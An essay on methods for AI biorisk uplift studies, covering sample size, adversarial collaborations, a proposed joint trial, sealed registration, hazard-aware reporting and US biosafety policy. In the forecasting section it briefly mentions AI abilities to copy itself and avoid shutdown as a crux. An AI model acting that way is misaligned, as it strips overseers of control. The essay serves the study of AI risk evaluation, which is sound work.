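The cheapest way to increase a sample is to replace people with software. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calculates that increasing a sample from 100 to 1,000 would raise the power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from about 52% to over 99.9%, and notes that a language model can generate the extra responses at almost no cost. In uplift studies, the added precision would be false because the extra responses would show only how one model imitates a beginner taking advice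 from another model. Simulated beginners also can't make physical mistakes, such as contaminating a dish of cells.

### The case for studying mechanisms

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that any of these fixes is worth making. They argue that a significance test does not make sense because participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is too hard to measure. They would instead have several observers independently record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and would give these observations as much weight as the success rates.

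Their best argument is that knowing how AI helps or misleads people can suggest a safeguard, while a P value cannot. After seeing volunteers confused by instructions for controls that did not exist, they proposed that models might refuse to give specific directions for operating common laboratory equipment. An account of mechanisms may also stay useful longer than a success rate, because researchers can quickly check whether a new model still makes a particular mistake, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with the cloning advice from the Active Site trial.

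Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from these studies. This is less convincing, because developers do decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A developer cannot learn from a description of how volunteers used a chatbot whether it made them more likely to succeed. Researchers can measure that effect and also study how the volunteers used the chatbot. Rodriguez and colleagues could study mechanisms in detail because Active Site had kept the conversations and notebooks from a randomized trial. The guidelines for AI trials recommend collecting interviews, recordings and chat logs alongside the numerical outcomes.

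### Averages and the rare capable attacker

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average effect, but one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* distinguishes the worst-case uplift of a determined attacker from the average improvement of a typical user. Seven of the 16 studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews were at least partly about worst-case misuse, yet researchers mostly recruited whoever was easy to reach.

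Suppose AI lets one beginner in 50 succeed where they would certainly have failed, and does nothing for anyone else. The overall success rate would rise from 6.6% to 8.6%, and a trial would need about 2,200 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If a million people had access to the model, 20,000 of them could do something they could not do before, although very few would want to misuse it. An average can also hide opposite effects, as when a chatbot helps people who notice its errors and misleads those who don't.

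As a rule of thumb for studying very persistent attackers, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a treatment group of about 100 people to observe successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. That is too few to rely on, because a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such case. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 people. Even then, researchers would have trouble showing that a person who succeeded did so because of AI.

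The Active Site trial offers some evidence that ability is concentrated in a few people. Nine people in the internet-only arm succeeded at virus production, and five of them also completed the other two core tasks. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, fewer than two of the nine would have succeeded at cloning too. The statistical models that allowed for differences in individual skill also predicted the results much better than those that did not.

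Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more from AI, but could do so only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning succeeded more often, but the team found no sign that AI helped them more than others (P = 0.90), or that its effect depended on earlier experience with biology or language models. These null results are weak evidence, because the trial was too small even to detect AI's overall effect, and the guidelines for AI trials estimate that detecting a difference in effect between groups takes about four times as many participants.

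*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of users and levels of expertise. It predicts that well-resourced groups will gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but warns that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands. Researchers could follow this advice by recruiting skilled people or by using a screening test to choose the most promising beginners. The results would not generalize to ordinary users, and researchers would have to choose the participants before the trial, because the best performers picked afterward would include some who were just lucky.

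The 127 Active Site participants who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, on a scale where the general population averages 100. Five people completed all three core tasks with only the internet. A chatbot might save such people time without changing what they can do, and a trial that counts only successes would record no uplift for them.

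## Joint studies by skeptics and worried researchers

A larger sample makes a result more precise, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the trial tested the wrong task. An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design the study together, brings out such objections before the trial starts. It usually has five steps:

1. Each side's view goes on paper in words that the people who hold it accept.
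2. The two sides find a test for which their views predict different results.
3. They write down what each possible result would show, including which results would change their minds.
4. They appoint a neutral party to settle disputes and look after the data.
5. They publish together, whatever the result, and explain any disagreement that remains.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presented adversarial collaboration as a new method. A few months later, an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal acknowledged that the psychologist Edwin Locke had already used a similar method with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

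### What joint studies have achieved

Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a well-known error in judging probability. Researchers describe Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and ask some participants how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers. Others estimate how many are "bank tellers and feminists" and tend to give a higher number, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

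Kahneman thought people were comparing Linda with a stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them took the phrase to mean everyone who is either a bank teller or a feminist, in which case a higher number is not a mistake. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists," which rules out that reading, and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Mellers was the neutral arbiter and collected the data.

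| Experiment | Other categories shown | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | One | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five, ranked before estimating | 14 | 26 | 23 |

With Hertwig's wording, the error disappeared in the experiment Hertwig proposed and returned in the one Kahneman proposed. Working separately, each could have published the experiment that favored him and kept his original view. Together they found that the result depended on whether people saw other categories to compare, which neither had expected. They still disagreed about the explanation, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes avoid the error. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports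 that a 2021 repeat found the error again in the Linda problem and found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

Mellers and colleagues also drew up rules for later teams. Both sides should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. That last rule would be valuable in biorisk research, where a company might not want to publish an unwelcome result.

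*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger collaboration between supporters of the two theories and researchers who favored neither. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain, in networks that influence themselves.

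The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and letters for up to a second and a half while researchers recorded their brain activity. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the researchers did not find the second burst. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible, but the synchrony was brief. The collaborators had registered these predictions with pass and fail criteria, and the theorists took no part in collecting or analyzing the data.

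Neither side abandoned its theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of integrated information theory thought the results backed their overall claim, while workspace theorists published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They had pointed out that the experiment tested where and when the brain is active, so a theorist could revise those details and keep the theory's mathematical core. The two sides had at least agreed beforehand how much weight each prediction deserved. Biorisk researchers would need to do the same, because otherwise a side could test only its minor claims and lose little if they failed.

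*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought it produced better research, and serious conflicts were rare. Participants seldom abandoned their theories. One said that people "don't seem to change their minds much. They just open them a little wider." These answers probably make the method look easier than it is, because every respondent came from a project that had been published or was close to publication.

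### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 worried participants and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.1%.

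The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would most change their estimates of the long-term risk. To assess a possible crux, a participant must estimate the chance that the event will happen, the risk of catastrophe if it does, and the risk if it doesn't.

Good cruxes are rare because two people can expect an answer to bring their estimates closer only if they disagree about what the answer will be. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a skeptic puts it at 1%, and both see a 20% chance that evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030. Finding it would raise their estimates to 35% and 3%, a gap of 32 points. Not finding it would lower them to 22.5% and 0.5%, a gap of 22 points. The expected gap is 0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 22 = 24 points, the same as today's, because each person's current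 estimate is already the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by their probabilities.

The best crux the project found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

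By the end of the project, the median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics. Six members of the worried group had lowered their estimates, and the debate was not the only reason. Three of the six credited the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock. They differed in outlook. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Worried participants gave such arguments more weight and noted that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct when they arrived. The groups were closer on the distant future. The median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 30% among skeptics and 40% among worried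 participants.

Past accuracy also hasn't shown which side to trust. Nine of the 11 skeptics were "superforecasters," people with proven forecasting records, while all the worried participants were experts in relevant fields. An earlier tournament had compared superforecasters with subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

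Biorisk researchers disagree partly about what beginners can do in a laboratory. A trial can test that in a few months, which gives the researchers an advantage over these forecasters.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The main biological crux is whether inexperienced people can acquire the practical skill that an attack requires. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that beginners can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a procedure in order and recognize common failures in weeks to months. By their estimate, diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this expert judgment is a real barrier but deny that the simplest route to misuse depends on it.

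To show that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the about 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a yearly contest in engineering living things. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because students generally have teachers and the totals leave out people who tried and gave up.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) also argues that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes do such work, but not how many others failed. It may also be a poor guide to biology, since a chemist doesn't have to keep the materials alive.

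The skeptics' best argument is about organization more than manual skill. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that assessors underestimate how hard it is to integrate the stages of a weapons program and to build a lasting system of people and equipment. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* covers failures in state programs that had ample resources. Vogel similarly complains that biological threat assessors focus on AI technology and neglect how humans and machines work together.

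Suppose a project has six stages and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting through each. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all six is only 26%. But if the beginner notices every failure and can retry each stage once, the chance rises to 96% per stage and 78% for the whole project. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether beginners can notice and fix failures. SecureBio's scientists think beginners can learn to spot common failures fairly quickly. Skeptics can reply that failures in a long project are often uncommon ones, or go unnoticed until a later stage. The Active Site trial could not test this, because nobody had to connect its tasks into one project.

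### A joint protocol

A joint trial could test that missing step with a harmless project, unrelated to any pathogen, in which participants must start each stage with whatever they produced in the previous one. Both sides would agree on the project and on which supplies will be faulty, so that neither can later object to the obstacles. A university's clinical trials unit with no stake in the dispute would run the randomization and hold the data.

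The unit would assign 300 beginners to use only the internet, 300 to use the internet and AI, and 100 to use the internet and work with an experienced mentor. If tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person, the beginners with mentors should do much better than those with only the internet. If they don't, the project was a poor test of tacit knowledge, and neither side has to concede anything.

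The two sides would then agree in advance on thresholds for two questions, illustrated here with invented numbers. The first question is whether inexperience is a strong barrier without AI, with a threshold of 10% of the internet-only group finishing. The second is whether AI helps much, with a threshold of a 10-percentage-point increase in the completion rate. A side would concede a question only if the whole 95% confidence interval fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

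| Finish with internet only (of 300) | Finish with AI (of 300) | Gain with AI, in points (95% interval) | Is inexperience a strong barrier? | Does AI help much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18 | 1 (−3 to 5) | Worried side concedes that it is | Worried side concedes that it doesn't |
| 15 | 75 | 20 (15 to 25) | Worried side concedes that it is | Skeptics concede that it does |
| 60 | 120 | 20 (13 to 27) | Skeptics concede that it isn't | Skeptics concede that it does |
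| 117 | 120 | 1 (−7 to 9) | Skeptics concede that it isn't | Worried side concedes that it doesn't |
| 60 | 90 | 10 (3 to 17) | Skeptics concede that it isn't | Neither side concedes |

Asking separately how much AI helps and how many beginners can finish without it prevents a common confusion. If 117 people finish without AI and 120 finish with it, the skeptics are right that AI adds little, but it is alarming that so many beginners didn't need it.

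Each side would also sign the text of its concession before the trial. Skeptics might agree to say that AI can replace much of what a mentor provides on a project of this kind. Worried researchers might agree to say that the models tested give beginners little help with lab work, and to stop citing those models' scores on written tests as evidence that they help. Neither statement would mention an attack, because the trial would not test one.

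Before recruiting anyone, the trials unit should privately ask each side how likely it considers the outcome in each row of the table. If their answers match, the two sides have no reason to expect the trial to bring them closer, and they should look for another test.

Even a trial this large might be inconclusive. If AI really raised the completion rate from 20% to 40%, the interval would lie entirely above the 10-point threshold only about 78% of the time. At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial of 700 people would cost about $8.7 million, not including pay for the mentors.

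### Active Site's advisory board

Active Site's trial had some features of an adversarial collaboration. Its ten-member advisory board included Vogel and experts in virology, biosecurity and national security. Hong and colleagues report that the board advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results, and authorized publication.

The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it or over how the team ran the trial.

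That arrangement protected the study's design better than its publication. A board that authorizes publication can presumably also refuse it, and two of the ten members represented funders, including an AI industry body. There is no sign that anyone tried to block or soften the results. Still, a joint study would do better to leave the hazard review to people whose employers did not fund the work.

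The bigger difference is that an adviser doesn't have to commit to anything. Hong and colleagues do not report that Vogel or any other member said beforehand which result would change their mind. The companion survey collected forecasts, but someone who predicts that 27% of people with AI will finish hasn't said what they would conclude if only 5% did. The advisers also did not co-author the paper or add their own discussion, so readers cannot learn from it whether Vogel considered the trial a fair test.

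Staff from SecureBio, RAND, Johns Hopkins University and six AI companies also helped design and run the trial. Their expertise was useful, but most of it came from organizations that worry about AI biorisk or sell AI models. One critic on a board of ten can point out a flaw but cannot make the team fix it. A later trial could correct much of this with little extra effort by having advisers register their predictions and concessions, then printing a short comment from anyone who disagrees with the paper.

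### Who takes part and what they can settle

Finding someone to represent the skeptics is difficult because they doubt different things. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasize skill and organization, 1a3orn objected to missing control groups, and some researchers at AI companies have a commercial interest in finding little danger. A trial that satisfies one may not satisfy the rest, and a concession binds only the person who signed it. The organizers' contacts also influence who takes part. In the 2023 forecasting project, the worried participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing the most good. Organizers could instead ask several published critics to nominate the skeptics, and record each skeptic's concession separately.

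Worried organizations and AI companies can pay for laboratories and get access to models that lack the usual safeguards, while a skeptical social scientist usually depends on them for both. Differences in status can also make it harder to object. One scholar told Isch and colleagues that the project had been more stressful at first because the coauthor who proposed it was roughly ten times more accomplished. A neutral party that controls the budget could pay both sides equally and give them the same access to models, but the two sides might still put in unequal effort. In the forecasting project, the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

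Vague predictions, such as Vogel's that AI-aided bioweapons development is "distant," let both sides explain away unfavorable results. SecureBio's "weeks to months" is more specific, but it could mean three weeks or ten months. If few people succeeded in an eight-week trial, SecureBio could say that the others had needed a little longer.

Even a perfect trial would leave some disagreements unresolved. Researchers can test whether beginners complete a harmless project, but not whether the simplest route to a real weapon demands more judgment than that project. A laboratory trial also cannot measure intent or show whether a secret group could hold together for years.

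The two sides may be able to agree on what to do without settling all of their disagreements. One skeptic in the forecasting project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. A joint study could therefore ask both sides, before the trial, which safeguards they would support under each possible result. If they chose the same safeguard for every result, a developer or government could adopt it without waiting for the trial.

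## Registration and replication when details are hazardous

Skeptics who join a trial can read its full protocol, but everyone else depends on what the team publishes. Registration works only if outsiders can compare the plan with the paper, and replication works only if another team can repeat the tasks. In biorisk research, the documents needed for these checks can be information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. For example, a rubric for grading attack plans lists what a good attack plan contains, and a transcript in which a chatbot leads a beginner to a dangerous answer shows other people what to ask.

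The studies that outsiders can check most easily tend to be the ones furthest from a real attack, because the details of realistic scenarios are more hazardous to publish. Active Site used harmless organisms, so it could put its success criteria, registration appendix, analysis plan and code online. Anthropic could not publish the rubric for its trial on acquiring a bioweapon as freely.

### Sorting what a study contains

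Much of what readers need is harmless, and a team can sort the rest by who needs to see it.

| Material | Who could see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses, primary outcome, sample size, statistical test, decision rule | Everyone | They don't help an attacker |
| Participants' background, time allowed, models and safeguards, blinding | Everyone | Readers need them to interpret the result |
| Success rates in each arm | Everyone, after a fixed delay if the result is alarming | The developer may need time to add safeguards |
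| Chat logs and notebooks from harmless laboratory work | Approved researchers | They may identify participants |
| Task lists and rubrics for attack planning | Cleared reviewers | They work as answer keys |
| Successful attack plans and transcripts of dangerous help | As few people as possible | Anyone who obtained a copy could use it |

A company can publish its decision rule even if it keeps the task confidential. It could register that it will add safeguards unless the trial rules out a doubling of the success rate on "Task A," without describing Task A. Readers could then hold the company to that threshold, although they couldn't judge whether Task A was a sensible choice.

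For some material, it is hard to decide whether to publish. Defenders could use a chart of the stages at which a model helps most to decide what to guard, but attackers could learn from it where to use the model. Rubrics also have a reason to stay private that is unrelated to misuse. If the answers appear online, later models may learn them in training and score well without being more capable. This reason no longer applies once researchers retire the test.

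### What goes missing, and why

Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published. Published studies can also lack detail. One interviewee said that company reports often make it "very difficult to know what was actually done." The interviewee could not tell whether participants took a multiple-choice exam or worked on an intensive planning exercise, or whether they had a day or a week, although disclosing the time limit would not help an attacker.

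Another interviewee suggested contracts that guarantee researchers the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues point out that this depends on bargaining power, and a researcher who needs a company's unreleased model has little. They approached 53 people for their own project, but only one person at an AI company agreed to an interview, which they think was probably because of restrictions on disclosure.

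Developers have a serious case for withholding details, because they can publish an omitted detail later but cannot take back a published one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who run or publish a study of AI assistance with weapons could inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. McCaslin and colleagues, who want companies to disclose more, still accept that some details should stay private, such as how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens.

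Ho and Berg accept part of this argument but think hazard is "unlikely to be the full story." Companies also leave out details that seem harmless, such as who did the red-teaming and how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. The missing maximum score in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 is another example. Ho and Berg add that readers largely have to trust even the most forthcoming companies.

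Their examples show that hazard cannot explain every omission. Haste and trade secrets could produce the same gaps, so the examples don't establish that companies are hiding weak results. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules.

Skeptics worry that secrecy shields weak evidence, and examples from other industries support that concern. McCaslin and colleagues cite three cases in which companies concealed a danger: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, the tobacco industry funded research selectively, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Secret evidence is equally hard to test when it supports an alarming claim. The public could not examine the intelligence behind the supposed mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq, and some of the citations that the blogger 1a3orn traced ended in company statements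 based on unpublished data.

### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues published their reporting standard, STREAM, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as how a test relates to a threat, how graders scored it, and how the company interpreted the result. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all 28.

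Under the standard, a company can leave out a hazardous detail without losing credit if it confirms that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. Companies can also publish redacted examples. In a sample that accompanies the standard, labels replace the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps. The labels for the steps give the approximate length of the hidden text, and a note gives the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

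One criterion addresses the risk of a company changing its standards after seeing the results. The company must state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In a hypothetical example, a company tells British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices.

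As worded, the criterion would give full credit to a company that admitted it had registered nothing. This fits STREAM's purpose, which is to grade how well companies report their tests, not how good the tests are. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model is safe.

The 28 criteria are for benchmarks. For uplift studies, an appendix offers provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run them. It asks researchers to report:

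- how they chose the task and the measurements, and whether they consulted experts
- how they recruited participants, and the participants' education and experience
- what training in AI the participants received
- which models they used, with which safeguards and extra tools
- how they tried to prevent cheating, and any notable cases of it

Only the task description is likely to be hazardous, and the advice allows researchers to limit it. The appendix also recommends reporting standards from medicine, including CONSORT, a checklist for randomized trials. Hong and colleagues say the Active Site trial meets the 2025 version of CONSORT.

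STREAM's weak point is the statement from the independent party. "We received the rubric" is much less informative than "we rescored 60 plans with the rubric and reached the same result." Receiving the rubric after the study also wouldn't show that the company had written it before the study.

### Sealed registration, step by step

A team can use a cryptographic hash function to prove that a document existed on a certain date without publishing it. The function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or make a second file with the same fingerprint.

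A sealed registration could work as follows:

1. The team writes the full protocol, including the tasks, rubric, danger threshold and analysis code, and divides it into open and closed sections.
2. It adds a long random string to each closed section and computes a fingerprint for each one.
3. It deposits the closed sections with a trusted body that has no stake in the result, such as a university's clinical trials unit.
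4. It publishes the open sections and the fingerprints in an ordinary dated registry.
5. If it changes a closed section during the study, it deposits the new version and publishes a new fingerprint. The old one stays in the registry.
6. After the study, cleared reviewers recompute the fingerprints to confirm that they have the original files. They then compare the files with the data and the report.
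7. The reviewers publish a short statement of what matched, what changed and when, and whether any change affected the conclusion.

The random string in step 2 prevents outsiders from guessing what a closed section says. Suppose the section follows a public template and hides only an organism and a success standard, with 1,000 plausible organisms and 100 plausible standards. Without the random string, an outsider could fingerprint all 100,000 versions on a laptop and see which one matched. With a separate fingerprint for each section, the team can later open the section on the danger threshold while keeping the task list closed.

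Active Site did something similar when it registered the times of its random draws in advance. If it had also sealed its protocol, lowering the standard for virus production would have added a new fingerprint to the registry, dated after the last session. Reviewers could then have reported how many participants met the original standard.

A fingerprint proves that a particular file existed by a given date and that nobody has altered it since. It does not protect against other kinds of misconduct, which need separate safeguards.

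| What a team might do | Does the fingerprint expose it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold after seeing the result | Yes, once reviewers compare the files | Publishing the threshold openly |
| Seal several protocols and open the convenient one | No | A public count of everything the team deposits |
| Seal the protocol after looking at the data | No | An independent record of when participants started |
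| Never open an unwelcome study | No | A fixed date on which the depository announces whether a report has appeared |
| Seal a vague protocol | No | Reviewers who read it before the study starts |
| Invent or alter data | No | Checks of the original records |
| Choose a task that decides the answer | No | A skeptic among the early reviewers |

The fingerprint spares readers from having to trust the company or the depository to hand over the right file, but they still have to trust the reviewers' comparison. Depositing a hazardous protocol also creates another copy that someone could steal. A company could instead keep the only copy and publish just the fingerprint, but it could then refuse to open the file or say the file was lost.

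Fingerprints would also strengthen existing law. California lets companies redact their published safety documents but makes them keep the full versions for five years. If a company published a fingerprint of the full version on the same day as the redacted one, a regulator that asked for the full version four years later could confirm that it had received the original.

### Access for reviewers and replicators

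The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described documentation as a question of how much detail to give and to whom. They suggested tiered access, in which the public reads a summary and approved researchers see more.

The Active Site trial shows why the extra tier is worthwhile. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND could correct the count of workable cloning plans only because they had the participants' conversations and notebooks. But both organizations had helped with the trial, so their check was not fully independent.

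Reviewers can check a study without seeing everything. Suppose graders scored 5% of a study's 500 plans wrongly. If reviewers rescore 60 plans chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The company must not know in advance which plans the reviewers will rescore.

A team that wants to repeat a study needs more access than a reviewer does. Reviewers can read a rubric in a secure room and leave without a copy, while replicators have to keep the materials for months and show the tasks to new participants. For hazardous studies, it may be safer for a second team to design its own tasks from the public description. If the two teams find similar uplift, the result probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one task list. If they disagree, nobody will know whether the tasks, the participants or the models caused the difference.

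Choosing reviewers can bring back the problem of shared beliefs. People with security clearances often work for organizations that study threats, and academic skeptics may not have a clearance. A depository could ask each side to nominate a reviewer and help the skeptics' nominee get a clearance, although getting it might take longer than the study.

### Ethics, biosafety and publication review

A wet-lab trial normally goes through two reviews before it begins. An institutional review board protects the participants by checking, for example, that they understand the risks and are free to leave. An institutional biosafety committee checks that the organisms and procedures are safe for the people in the laboratory and the public. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider formal review of participant protections reasonable if laboratory uplift studies become a regular part of AI risk assessment.

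An outside review board, Advarra, approved Active Site's protocol and every amendment. Such a board could also help with registration, because it holds dated copies of documents that the public may never see. It could confirm the date of each amendment without releasing the documents.

For biosafety, Active Site chose a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease, both in the lowest of four risk groups. The human cells were in the second-lowest group and had tested negative for human pathogens.

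Neither kind of review focuses on whether publishing a study could help an attacker. Active Site left that question to its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues do not report what criteria the board used or whether it asked them to remove anything, so readers cannot tell how demanding its review was.

Before the first participant arrives, the board of a later trial could decide which figures the team will publish. Reviewers who already know the result may unconsciously judge an unwelcome one to be more hazardous. If an alarming result did call for delay, the board could postpone publication to a fixed date while the developer added safeguards.

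US biosafety rules may soon cover more trials. The current National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines apply to NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. These biohazards would include unmodified microbes that cause human disease, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). Institutions would also have to list their biosafety committee members online, which would help readers see who had approved a trial. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

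### US limits on the choice of organism

Federal policy also restricts how closely a trial can imitate a real threat. On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work with a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, or substantially risks, any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy replaces rules from 2024, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-emergency office.

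Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centered on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy considers what the research could lead to. A team therefore can't assume that a stand-in is acceptable because it isn't on a list. The exercises in the Active Site trial would probably not qualify as dangerous, since the virus does not cause disease. But a team that wanted a more realistic stand-in, such as a weakened relative of a dangerous virus, might have to show that its work could not produce any of the seven outcomes.

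Borderline projects that seek federal money will need a recommendation from an independent national board. The board should try to finish its review within 90 days, which is longer than Active Site's participants spent in the laboratory. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Federally funded borderline work remains suspended until that guidance and the review system are in place.

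The policy covers research with biological agents and generally exempts purely computational work, so a team can still ask volunteers to plan an attack on paper. The rules therefore push researchers toward either harmless laboratory tasks, which they can describe openly, or realistic written tasks, whose details they often have to withhold.

Privately funded trials have more freedom for now, but institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must screen all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report dangerous or borderline projects each year. The government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight, but warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for federal funds later. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will explore extending controls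 to private funding. It also quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories will impede the country's response to outbreaks. Extending the controls could directly affect uplift research, since an industry body and private foundations paid for the Active Site trial.

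## How the 2025 trial's result was interpreted

The Active Site trial combined random assignment, a registered primary outcome and blinded testing. Its reception is therefore a good test of whether results obtained with these methods change people's minds, especially because the Forecasting Research Institute had asked people what they expected before anyone knew the result.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the institute's survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted how many beginners would complete all three core tasks. The table shows the median predictions.

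| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The virologists were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

The virologists' main mistake was about beginners, not AI. They expected almost a third of beginners to succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But they expected only a modest relative gain from AI, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks with their pooled model. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individual virologists expected.)

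### Who changed their minds

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

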